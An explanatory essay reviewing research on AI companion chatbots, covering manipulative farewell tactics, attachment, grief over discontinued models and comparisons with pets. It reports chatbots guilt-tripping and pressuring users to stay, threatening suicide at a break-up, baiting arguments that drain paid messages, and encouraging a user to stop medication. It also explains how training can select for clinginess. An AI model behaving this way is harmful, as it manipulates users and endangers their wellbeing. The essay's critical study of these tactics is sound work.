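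De Freitas says that AI companions "uniquely" engage the caregiving system as well as the attachment system, but this contradicts his own comparison, in which both pets and people elicit care. Dogs are the obvious precedent, since an owner who walks out on a whining dog also leaves a source of comfort that appears to need them.

Machines invited attachment before chatbots did. The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, showed a baby alien that died if its owner neglected it. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described such objects as pushing people's "evolutionary buttons", as Karpas (2026) recalls in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*. Children and adults looked after the toy even though they knew it wasn't alive.

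Chatbots can make more precisely targeted emotional appeals than a dog or a Tamagotchi can. A chatbot can put its supposed distress into words and refer to the user's own life, just as the user wants to leave. A dog can't explain that it will be lonely, and a Tamagotchi made the same demands of everyone.

### What happens when users say goodbye

In a preliminary study of three apps, De Freitas and two colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and that people were more likely to do so after longer conversations. Users don't need to say goodbye to close an app, but doing so signals that they are about to leave while the chatbot can still reply.

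The team then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing. They held 200 conversations on each, 1,200 in all. After the chatbot replied to four messages, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the response. Two people independently sorted the responses and agreed almost perfectly.

Manipulative replies made up 59% of responses on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. "The number was much, much larger than any of us had anticipated," De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

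Accounts of the audit differ on the number of apps and the overall rate. The often-quoted 37% excludes Flourish; including it would bring the rate across all six apps to 31%. De Freitas's 2026 working paper refers to five apps in one place and six in another. The latest summary, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives the rate as "over one-third", which fits the rate for the five apps that used the tactics.

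The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, and some replies used more than one. They then ran three experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the team built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person sent a farewell and received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated, among other things, whether it would make them stop using the app.

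The table combines results from the audit and these two experiments. The first column of figures gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

| Reply to the farewell | Share in audit | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
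| Restraint: acts as if the user can't leave, for example by grabbing an arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit: suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: says leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

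All five tactics that the team tested kept people chatting longer than a friendly goodbye did. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing". It added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. Harvard Gazette reported that engagement rose as much as 14-fold, but that ratio is large because people who got a friendly goodbye sent almost no further messages.

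Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The team read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once more, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% of the replies were polite. One person reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Others were annoyed, especially when the chatbot pretended to grab their arm. Replies to that included "Are you threatening me?"

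To find out why people stayed, the team asked them how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. The team then used mediation analysis, which estimated how much of the reply's effect came through each feeling. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick rebuke and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase.

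These explanations are less certain than the finding that the tactics prolong conversations. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, but they could not assign the feelings, which people reported only after they had finished chatting. The replies also differed in more than their emotional content. "I want to say one more thing" invites a response more than "take care" does, so ordinary conversational habit may account for some of the difference.

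The results for guilt and emotional neglect fit poorly with the idea of caregiving capture. De Freitas cites this research as direct evidence for the idea, and the audit does show that apps appeal to people's concern for the AI. But the clearest such appeal, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for the shortest time of the five, and guilt did not explain its effect.

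The experiment may have been a poor test, because few people feel responsible for a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. De Freitas predicts that the appeals will work better on users who are already attached. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment with people and the companions they already use. He also predicts that feeling responsible for an AI will lead people to care less for one another, which is harder to test.

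The second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied the length of the conversation before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. This suggests that curiosity doesn't depend on a relationship, but ten extra minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is too small a difference to show whether months with a companion would change the effect.

In the last experiment, the crudest tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, made people much more likely to say that they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hint had neither effect. De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation of this kind. But the participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed some manipulation without minding it enough to leave. According to the Harvard VPAL summary, curiosity had less effect on people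 who perceived an intent to manipulate them.

### Companions that resist break-ups

Ending a relationship is a bigger step than leaving for the night. The Harvard Gazette reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion, so how a companion responds to a break-up could affect many people.

The most serious case in Chen and Hiniker's September 2026 study involved a 21-year-old woman and a companion on Character.AI. The character seemed like a gentleman at first, but then it began to insult her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

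Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". This case does not establish that. Another user had based the character on a man in a book who had a mental illness, so the model may have produced the threat by imitating him, rather than because the company designed it to retain customers. The company still provided the model, and no safeguard prevented the threat.

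The other cases were milder. The woman with the Replika decided to delete it after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her "second-guess everything", but she eventually left. When she logged in again several years later to find material for the study, it wrote that it had missed her. It had earlier agreed that she should go out and talk to people, but added in the same message that until then she always had it.

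The clearest example of a chatbot's behavior leading to revenue came from a woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily "block" her after an argument, so that she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages. "Then you have to pay for more," she said. The company earned money from the arguments, but that doesn't show that it designed the chatbot to argue.

The study had only 16 participants, some recruited because they had posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which conversations to share. It therefore can't show how common these behaviours are. But it found the same kinds of behaviour on companion apps and general assistants in several countries, so a quirk of one product is unlikely to explain them all.

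### Catalogues of manipulative design

Designers call interfaces "dark patterns" when they steer people towards choices that benefit the company, for example by making a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the American digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, extends the term to chatbots. It examines general assistants and companion apps and lists 37 patterns.

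Some chatbots use familiar button tricks to keep users talking. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes an app called Cute AI that begs users to stay and offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". OpenAI added a reminder to take a break during long conversations, but users could answer only that they wanted to keep chatting or that the reminder was helpful. Other tricks occur in the conversation itself. When a researcher asked a Meta chatbot to promise to keep a secret, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", even though Meta receives what users type.

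Hiniker and colleagues concentrate on patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They describe seven:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- soliciting care
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

These categories overlap. As an example of gaslighting, Hiniker and colleagues describe a user who wished she didn't have to take medication for a mental health disorder. The Character.AI chatbot encouraged her to stop and to hide the pills from her parents. This dangerous advice could as easily be classed as excessive validation, since it endorsed what she already wanted. They call their list a starting point.

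*Emotional Engagement by Design* (Bittner, Skrzyppek and Ostern, 2025) classifies chatbot features by the chatbot's identity, how its interactions work and how emotionally engaging it is, without assuming that the features are manipulative. This neutral approach is useful because many features have both good and bad uses. Memory, for example, can make a chatbot's support more relevant or its appeals harder to resist. A later section discusses when such features become manipulative.

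### How training can select for clinginess

A company could instruct a chatbot to keep people talking. The same behaviour can also arise without anyone asking for it, because developers choose between versions of a chatbot by their results, much as early people may have shaped dogs.

Developers start with a language model trained to predict text from a huge amount of human writing, which presumably includes many scenes in which one lover begs another to stay. To adjust the model, they often have people compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new replies. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies with high scores.

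A slight preference among raters can greatly change how often a chatbot gives a particular reply. The standard version of this method also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from the original model. If training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that before training, a chatbot responds to goodbyes with a clingy message 2% of the time and a plain one otherwise. If the clingy message scores higher by 2.3 times β, its odds rise tenfold and it appears about 17% of the time. If the difference is twice as large, it appears about 67% of the time. For this to happen, raters only have to find the clingy message slightly warmer, and nobody has to write a rule about goodbyes.

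Product testing can select for the same behaviour without any ratings. A company gives half its users one version of a chatbot and half another, then keeps the version that more people return to the following week. That version may win because it ends every message with a question or seems hurt when people leave. The test measures only how many people return, and the employees who chose the version may never have read its conversations.

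Such tests measure what people come back to, which can differ from what they enjoy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out that people sometimes keep wanting an experience while liking it less and less. The results with Jessie show a version of this over a few minutes, since people stayed longer, but not because of enjoyment. Users may also change in response to the chatbot. *Tool or Companion?* describes a loop in which training moves a model towards its users' preferences while the users come to rely on what the model reinforces. Someone who gets used to constant agreement may then give a lower rating to a chatbot that disagrees.

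It is hard to tell from the outside whether this has happened in any particular app. Hiniker and colleagues say only that manipulative patterns could be by-products of training for profit, and msg global's *Manipulative Tactics of AI Chatbots* reports De Freitas's view that companies may not always realise what their chatbots are doing. Flourish has no manipulative farewells, which shows that a companion app can do without them. But Flourish differs from PolyBuzz in much more than its business goals. PolyBuzz users talk to fictional characters, and a dramatic character may cling to people because its creator wrote it that way. Separating these causes would require access to the companies' instructions, training data and test results.

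If companies do select for retention, the length of their tests will affect which tactics they keep. A test that covers only the minutes after a user says goodbye would favour almost anything that provokes a reply, including a threat. A test that runs for months would also count the people who quit in disgust, so it should eliminate the crudest appeals. It would be less likely to eliminate a hint that there is one more thing to say, because in the experiment that tactic kept people chatting longest and made them no more inclined to quit.

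## Whether people's bonds with chatbots are attachments

Someone who keeps chatting because a chatbot hinted at something interesting may be no more attached to it than to a television series that ends on a cliffhanger. Longer relationships are harder to judge, and psychologists disagree about whether users of companion chatbots show the four markers of attachment. De Freitas argues that they show all four. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues, who wrote the review of 12 studies that Dolan describes, think the evidence establishes neither attachment nor a distinct addiction.

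In Strange Situation experiments with dogs, the dog seeks comfort and the owner provides it. A user who goes to a chatbot for comfort is therefore in the dog's position, although writers who compare bonds with chatbots to bonds with dogs usually liken the user to the owner. Experimenters have tested dogs for the markers of attachment far more directly than they have tested chatbot users.

### Staying close

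Dogs follow their owners and pull towards them when the owners walk away, so observers can see this sign of attachment directly. A chatbot never walks away from its user, so De Freitas relies instead on habits, such as daily conversations with Replika, and on how close users say they feel.

The main evidence on closeness comes from De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They recruited 101 users from Replika forums on Reddit and asked them about eight relationships, including with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite app and their Replika. Users rated closeness by choosing from seven pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and closer only to the family member than to their Replika. Ratings of support and satisfaction followed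 the same pattern. In a similar survey that De Freitas cites, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

The Replika users were unusual. Most paid for a monthly subscription, and 37% regarded their Replika as a partner. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers think may mean the users were more reclusive than most people.

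A feeling of closeness is also different from the behaviour Bowlby described, in which an infant makes an effort to get back to someone. Opening an app every day takes little effort. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or heavy reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions. Stronger evidence of attachment would be that people went to one particular chatbot when frightened and would not accept another.

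### Distress when a companion changes or disappears

Researchers can't easily take away someone's companion to see what happens, but companies have done it several times. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, over concerns about children seeing sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with their users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". In late March Luka let anyone who had joined before February go back to the old version.

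OpenAI made a comparable change in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced the new model in advance, but many users found it colder and less flattering than GPT-4o.

De Freitas and his colleagues studied both events in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that they analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT ones. Sadness and anger about loss also rose, more sharply for Replika. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this kind of loss, and about 15% of the ChatGPT ones, also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

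According to De Freitas, people who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and to long for the old version. Attachment theory predicts this, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to treat a chatbot as a partner.

The 2024 version of the research, which covers only Replika, shows more clearly what upset users. De Freitas and colleagues compared the weeks around the update that removed role-play with the same weeks a year earlier and with the weeks around a different Replika update. Neither comparison period had a similar rise in negative posts, so the removal of role-play very probably caused the rise.

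A program classified the emotion in each post, and two of the researchers checked 100 posts that it had labelled sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the Replika, and 40 described losing the Replika altogether. Posts that mentioned mental health rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of all posts after the update. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

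Many users were therefore reacting at least partly as customers who had lost something they paid for. The overall rise in negativity is a poor measure of grief, although grieving people can want their money back too. The number of posts per day also quadrupled after the update, so some of the change may have come from different people posting. De Freitas acknowledges that people who post on such forums are probably more devoted than the average user.

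The protest over GPT-4o was similarly mixed. A Syracuse University researcher analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign and found emotional attachment in about 27% of them, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. The researcher concluded that attachment alone did not drive the protest and that its main cause was OpenAI's decision to switch models without giving users a choice.

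OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then retired it permanently on 13 February 2026. The Guardian found many users in mourning as the date approached. They could recreate their companion's memories and quirks on another model, such as Claude, but said nothing compared to 4o. This refusal to accept a substitute is better evidence of attachment than sadness, because Ainsworth's definition requires the partner to be irreplaceable. It isn't conclusive, because people also refuse substitutes for ordinary products, as Coca-Cola drinkers did with New Coke.

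Experiments can separate losing a relationship from losing a useful product, at least when people imagine the loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Their expected mourning for the original averaged 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 among those who read that nothing had changed. If the company also offered the old version back, expected mourning after the cold update fell to 39.

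In another experiment, 302 users imagined improvements to a companion. The rating was 14 for no change, 21 if the companion understood language better, and 40 if the improvement meant that it was now talking to more than 8,000 other people and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Users accepted that this last version was more capable, so their reaction had little to do with how well the product worked. But people often mispredict their own feelings, and neither experiment measured what anyone felt after a real loss.

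When the app Soulmate shut down in 2023, a user named Mike lost Anne, the companion he had created there. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he told the communication researcher Jaime Banks, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* He hoped she could come back.

Many more people lost companions in China on 15 July 2026, when new national rules on human-like AI took effect and at least two major platforms removed the characters that users had built. 凤凰网's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 2026) describes several users' reactions. A graduate student, Xiaojing, tried desperately to move her companion elsewhere. Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong, decided not to move hers, a character called Ai Rui. She told nobody about the relationship, but at night she reread their old conversations until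 she fell asleep.

These accounts are moving, but they don't show how common such grief is. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Users often described distress at separation, depressive symptoms and grief. The review included only open-access studies and excluded research that wasn't about dependence or grief, so its sample probably contains few users who got over the loss easily. The reviewers conclude only that users' reactions have "descriptive similarities" to a break-up, or to a bereavement that other people don't recognise.

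Asking users to give up their chatbot for a while would be a more direct test of separation distress. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so probably few of them regarded it as a companion. The same experiment with devoted Replika users might turn out very differently.

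### Grief for pets and for chatbots

De Freitas and colleagues also compared pets and chatbots directly, in a survey of 120 Replika users. They asked each person to imagine that their Replika had ceased to exist, and then the same for a pet, a car, and a favourite app, brand, game character and voice assistant. They measured disappointment and mourning separately to avoid mistaking one for the other. To measure mourning, they asked whether people would mourn the loss and whether life would have less meaning.

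On a 100-point scale, people rated how much they expected to mourn the loss of their Replika at an average of 64, higher than for any of the other products and well above the 47 for a favourite brand. But they expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of a favourite app (75.4) as by the loss of their Replika (74.9). The gap in mourning but not in disappointment suggests that they saw the Replika as more than a product they liked.

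Even committed Replika users, recruited with the help of the company's chief executive, expected to mourn a pet more than their chatbot, at an average of 75. De Freitas takes these results as support for his claim that AI companions are "hyper attachment objects", which draw especially strong attachment because they combine so many inviting features. The result for pets fits that claim badly, because he credits chatbots with more of these features than pets. Something his list leaves out, such as touch or the fact that an animal can really die, may matter more than agreement or constant praise.

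*Neurobiology of Pet Loss Grief* (Ngo, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites a large British study in which 7.5% of bereaved pet owners met the criteria for prolonged grief disorder, a diagnosis for severe grief that does not ease with time. Their symptoms had the same structure as those of people grieving for a human. The Reddit research on chatbots detected words in posts and did not diagnose anyone, so the 20% of loss posts that mentioned mental health can't be compared with the 7.5% of pet owners.

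Ngo and colleagues write that people often dismiss grief for a pet as an overreaction, which leaves owners without support. Someone mourning a chatbot will presumably get even less sympathy.

Losing a chatbot differs from losing a dog, though. Owners usually know that their dog will grow old and die before them. Because a chatbot has no natural lifespan, the relationship tends to end when the user leaves or the company changes or closes the product. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) note in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for these relationships.

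A company can also reverse its decision, as both Luka and OpenAI did, so users have a reason to protest and hope. The #Keep4o campaign looks like attachment behaviour as Bowlby described it, since he expected separated infants to protest to get their caregiver back. But a boycott over a discontinued product would look much the same.

A more basic difficulty is that people grieve at the end of any affectional bond, not only an attachment, as Ainsworth pointed out. The best evidence about chatbots comes from the loss studies, which give good reason to think that some users have a lasting bond with a particular companion. To show that this bond is an attachment, researchers would also need evidence that the companion gives its user a sense of security.

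### Comfort and confidence

Many users go to a chatbot for comfort. A month after her chatbot, Ai Rui, disappeared, Cheng Yu was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables. Before, she would have sent him a photograph of the cut and waited for him to fuss over her. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort when hurt is using it as a safe haven, which is more specific than feeling better after talking to it.

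De Freitas's evidence for this marker is mostly about feeling better. He cites a survey in which 12% of American teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. He also cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion briefly relieved loneliness, about as well as talking to a human stranger did. People don't become attached to a stranger after one conversation, so they can evidently get this relief without attachment.

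The evidence for dogs is more specific, since Gácsi's group put dogs under stress to test whether their owners served as a safe haven. Owners may also find a safe haven in their dogs. Ngo and colleagues report that in some experiments a pet calmed people under stress better than their spouse did, perhaps because an animal doesn't judge. A pet can calm someone without being their safe haven, but these experiments did test people under stress.

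The secure base is the weakest part of the case for chatbots, as De Freitas himself says. Researchers have watched dogs use their owners as one in the Strange Situation. For chatbots, De Freitas relies on several less direct findings:

- Students who used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university than students who did not use it.
- In the survey of teenagers, 18% had used an AI companion to practise social interactions.
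- Users who saw a companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

A secure base gives people confidence because they know the attachment figure is there if something goes wrong. None of these studies measured that, so their results could have other explanations. A teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot can gain confidence from the practice without being attached to the chatbot, and people could feel more connected to a university because of the app's advice.

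An experiment modelled on the Strange Situation could test whether people's bonds with chatbots are attachments. Researchers could give people a stressful task, such as preparing a speech for strangers, and let some contact their own chatbot companion, some an unfamiliar chatbot with the same abilities, and some nobody. If people were attached to their companion, it should calm them more than the unfamiliar chatbot would, and they should then attempt harder things. Researchers would still need to rule out familiarity as the explanation, as they do with dogs, but finding that people's own companions helped more would be much better evidence of attachment than any now available.

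### Where De Freitas and the reviewers disagree

Both sides of the dispute largely agree on what attachment means. Impram and Szabo's team judged the research against the same four markers as De Freitas, and both sides distinguish attachment from liking and frequent use. *What is Digital Attachment?*, by other researchers, proposes a separate category for sustained, emotionally invested bonds with digital entities that respond or seem to respond. Under that definition, many Replika users would count as attached even if their chatbot never served as a secure base, but this would not settle whether their bonds meet the four markers.

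De Freitas and the reviewers disagree most about how much evidence each marker needs. De Freitas collects findings that resemble the markers and argues that attachment theory explains them together. His evidence for the different markers comes from different people, who often used different apps. For example, the people who felt close to Replika were not the students who felt more connected to their university. Impram's team asked what each study had measured, and by that standard, findings that only resemble the markers are not enough. Impram complained to Dolan that researchers often apply terms such as attachment and addiction to very different experiences.

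Questionnaires can make it hard to tell attachment from dependence. In a survey of 123 Replika users, described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. A person who feels terrible without their chatbot could be showing separation distress or withdrawal, and a questionnaire may record the same answer for both. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that some scales of "AI dependence" may confuse emotional reliance with needing the tool for work, while others measure strong attachment but not dependence.

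Questionnaires can also underestimate attachment. The journalists who interviewed Chinese users noticed that they seemed to avoid the word love, although love was a recurring theme in their stories. Users insisted that they were defending their digital intellectual property and were not emotionally dependent. Some may have meant it, but others may have been reluctant to admit that they were heartbroken.

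The two sides also drew on different data. Impram's team covered work from 2010 to 2025, so the final version of the Replika and GPT-5 research appeared too late for them to include. They covered physical robots, older scripted chatbots and modern chatbots, but kept them separate because a robot's body and a chatbot's flexible conversation create different conditions for a bond. De Freitas focuses on conversational companions, where the case for attachment is probably strongest.

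The review has weaknesses. The records of the original database search were lost, so the team had to check every included study against published records. They then dropped two sources and added one they had overlooked. The resulting set of 12 studies, including two preprints, is incomplete, and the team interpreted the results without pooling them. A review of this kind can show that particular studies fail to establish attachment, but not that chatbot users are unattached.

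On the evidence so far, Impram and Szabo's team are right that nobody has shown that chatbot users generally become attached to them, but De Freitas is probably right that some do. Someone who seeks out one companion when hurt, grieves when it disappears and refuses a replacement shows most of the signs of attachment that Ainsworth looked for. Such people exist, but we can't tell from their stories how many there are, and the large surveys did not include the questions needed to count them.

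### Who looks after whom

Dog owners and chatbot users might have quite different bonds even if both scored highly on a questionnaire about closeness. A dog needs its owner to feed it, walk it and take it to the vet. The owner may also get comfort from the dog, but provides most of the care. A chatbot needs no such care, and people mostly use companion chatbots to talk about themselves and feel better. In attachment theory, owning a dog draws heavily on the caregiving system, while using a chatbot draws mainly on the attachment system.

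The two mourning questions, on which pets scored 75 and Replika 64, can't distinguish losing someone to protect from losing a protector. A parent who loses a child and a child who loses a parent could give the same answer to "I would mourn the loss". The overlapping circles used to measure closeness have the same limitation.

The difference also matters in practice. Someone who loses a source of comfort may need another way to cope with bad days, but someone who loses an animal they cared for may miss the routine and the feeling of being needed, and a comforting chatbot would not replace either. A person who gets a dog for unconditional support also has to look after it, which may be inconvenient but gives them something to do for someone else.

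The roles overlap, since some owners rely heavily on their dogs for comfort, and chatbots that act needy can leave users feeling obliged to look after them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists this tendency to make users protective as a hazard separate from the chatbot's apparent anxiety about being abandoned. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be especially vulnerable to such appeals because they have fewer others to care for. He recommends measuring comfort-seeking and caregiving separately, which would also make comparisons with dogs more informative.

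Cheng Yu's last conversation with Ai Rui involved both. For a year he had comforted her after long days at the restaurant and told her how to look after her cracked hands. On the final evening she asked what he would like for dinner, and he asked for her beef stew. She told him to wait until she got home, but the platform had already deleted him, and the message did not go through.

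## What people gain from dogs, robots and chatbots

Attachment to a dog or a chatbot may do a person little good, and people can benefit from either without being attached to it. Most research on the benefits measures loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less contact with others than one wants. Loneliness differs from social isolation, which means having few contacts.

Researchers can randomly assign hundreds of people to use a chatbot, so the evidence on chatbots' short-term effects is fairly strong, but the main loneliness experiments lasted two weeks at most. A dog may live with its owner for more than a decade, but researchers can't randomly assign dogs to people who may not want them, so most of the evidence on dogs comes from people who chose to have one.

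### How dog owners differ from other people

*Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners* (Saunders, Parast and colleagues, 2017) analysed a survey of 42,044 Californian adults. About 73% of dog owners owned their home, compared with 48% of people without a cat or dog. Dog owners were also more likely to be married, and twice as likely to be white. People with money and a spouse tend to be healthier, so if a simple comparison finds that dog owners are in better health, the difference may be due to wealth and marriage rather than dogs.

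The bias can also make pets look harmful. In *Dog, cat, bird, fish, and other pet ownership and mortality*, Australian pet owners had higher incomes and less heart disease than other people, no doubt partly because they were younger, but more of them had anxiety or depression. *Demographic and contextual factors as moderators* found higher odds of both conditions among American pet owners, even after adjusting for other differences. Pets may be a strain, or anxious people may be more likely to get one.

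Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing owners with similar non-owners. Saunders and colleagues describe a German analysis in which pet owners went to the doctor less often than non-owners. The gap shrank from 0.44 visits to 0.28 when the researchers matched people on 11 characteristics. Matching can only account for characteristics that the survey recorded, so factors other than pets may also explain some of the remaining gap.

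The best-known medical findings contradict each other. In one group of heart attack patients, 6% of those with dogs died within a year, compared with 28% of those without. In another group, patients with dogs were more likely to have a second attack or go back to hospital. Both groups were small, and Saunders and colleagues conclude that we can infer little about dog owners in general from either result.

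Surveys of loneliness are no more encouraging. *Pet ownership, loneliness, and social isolation* (Kretzler, König and Hajek, 2022) reviewed 24 observational studies and found that adults with pets were less socially isolated. But a representative Swiss survey, *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health*, found that pet owners were as lonely as people without pets after adjustment for age, work, household size and similar factors. The estimate was precise enough to make a large difference unlikely.

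The evidence that pets make older people less lonely is mixed. Among 160 French people aged 75 or over in *Dog Companionship and Loneliness in Community‐Dwelling Older Adults*, dog owners were less lonely than the others, but only after statistical adjustment. *Does owning a pet protect older people against loneliness?* followed older people over several rounds of a survey and found that women with pets were 1.4 to 1.8 times as likely as other women to report loneliness. It found no link in men. Lonely women may be more likely to get a pet, which would explain the result even if pets don't make women lonelier.

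### What changes when a dog arrives

Following the same people before and after they get a dog avoids many of these problems. Powell, Edwards and colleagues (2019) did this with 71 people in Sydney in *Companion dog acquisition and mental well-being*. Seventeen got a dog within a month of the first questionnaire, 29 wanted a dog but waited until the study was over, and 25 did not want one. The people who waited are the best comparison for the new owners because they also wanted a dog.

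The new owners' loneliness fell by 8.4 points on a 60-point scale in the first three months, and was still 7.1 points below its starting level after eight months. But fewer of the new owners had a university degree, and when the researchers also adjusted for education, the groups no longer differed significantly in how their loneliness changed (p = 0.12). The study included only 17 new owners, all women, too few to settle whether the dogs had helped. It found no effect on psychological distress.

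*Short-term effects of pet acquisition and loss on well-being* (Mokos, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2025) used three 2020 surveys of 2,783 Hungarians. The invitation described a coronavirus study and did not mention pets, so it should not have attracted animal lovers in particular. Between surveys, 65 households acquired a pet, 21 of them a dog.

People were more cheerful in the first survey after getting a pet, but those with a new dog became less active, less calm and less cheerful across all three surveys. Mokos and colleagues conclude that a new pet brings a brief improvement, followed by a decline if the pet is a dog.

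The evidence for that decline is very weak. Seventeen of the 21 dogs arrived between the last two surveys, so only four people answered questions about life with their dog more than once. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data to check their results, only the fall in activity remained statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The pandemic may also have changed what it was like to have a new dog.

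Losing a pet had no measurable effect on wellbeing in the same surveys, which seems hard to reconcile with the severe grief that some owners suffer. But respondents did not always look after the pet themselves, and 36% of those whose household lost a dog had said it was not important to them. The Sydney participants had all wanted their dog and were responsible for its care. Dogs may well help people like them but do little for someone who lives with a dog that another family member chose to get.

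### Visiting dogs and robot animals

Researchers can randomly assign visits from a dog, even if they can't assign ownership. Beetz and colleagues list an experiment with 45 care home residents in which six weeks of visits reduced loneliness. In a second experiment, with 33 residents, loneliness fell more when residents saw the dog individually than in a group. The dogs therefore did more than give residents a reason to talk to each other, although residents visited individually may also have received more attention from the handler.

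*A pilot randomized controlled trial* tested therapy-dog visits in a psychiatric unit. Loneliness fell more among patients who received these visits than in the two comparison groups, whether or not the patients had a dog at home. The patients had little time to become attached to the visiting dog. The trial measured loneliness just before and after each session, so the results concern immediate relief.

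*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) cites pooled analyses in which neither animal therapy nor robot pets significantly reduced loneliness, though some studies of older people had better results.

One of those studies was the 2008 nursing-home trial by Marian Banks and her colleagues, in which residents reported as much attachment to an Aibo robot dog as to a live dog. Residents who had visits from either one became less lonely than residents who had neither. But loneliness did not decrease more among those who felt more attached, so attachment does not seem to be what helped them.

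A robot can also help people talk to each other. Beetz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 18 women with dementia had visits from a person alone, a person with a dog and a person with a robot dog. The women were more sociable when the visitor brought the dog or the robot, and the robot prompted longer looks and more conversation. The robot's novelty may have helped, since most of the women had presumably met many dogs and no robots.

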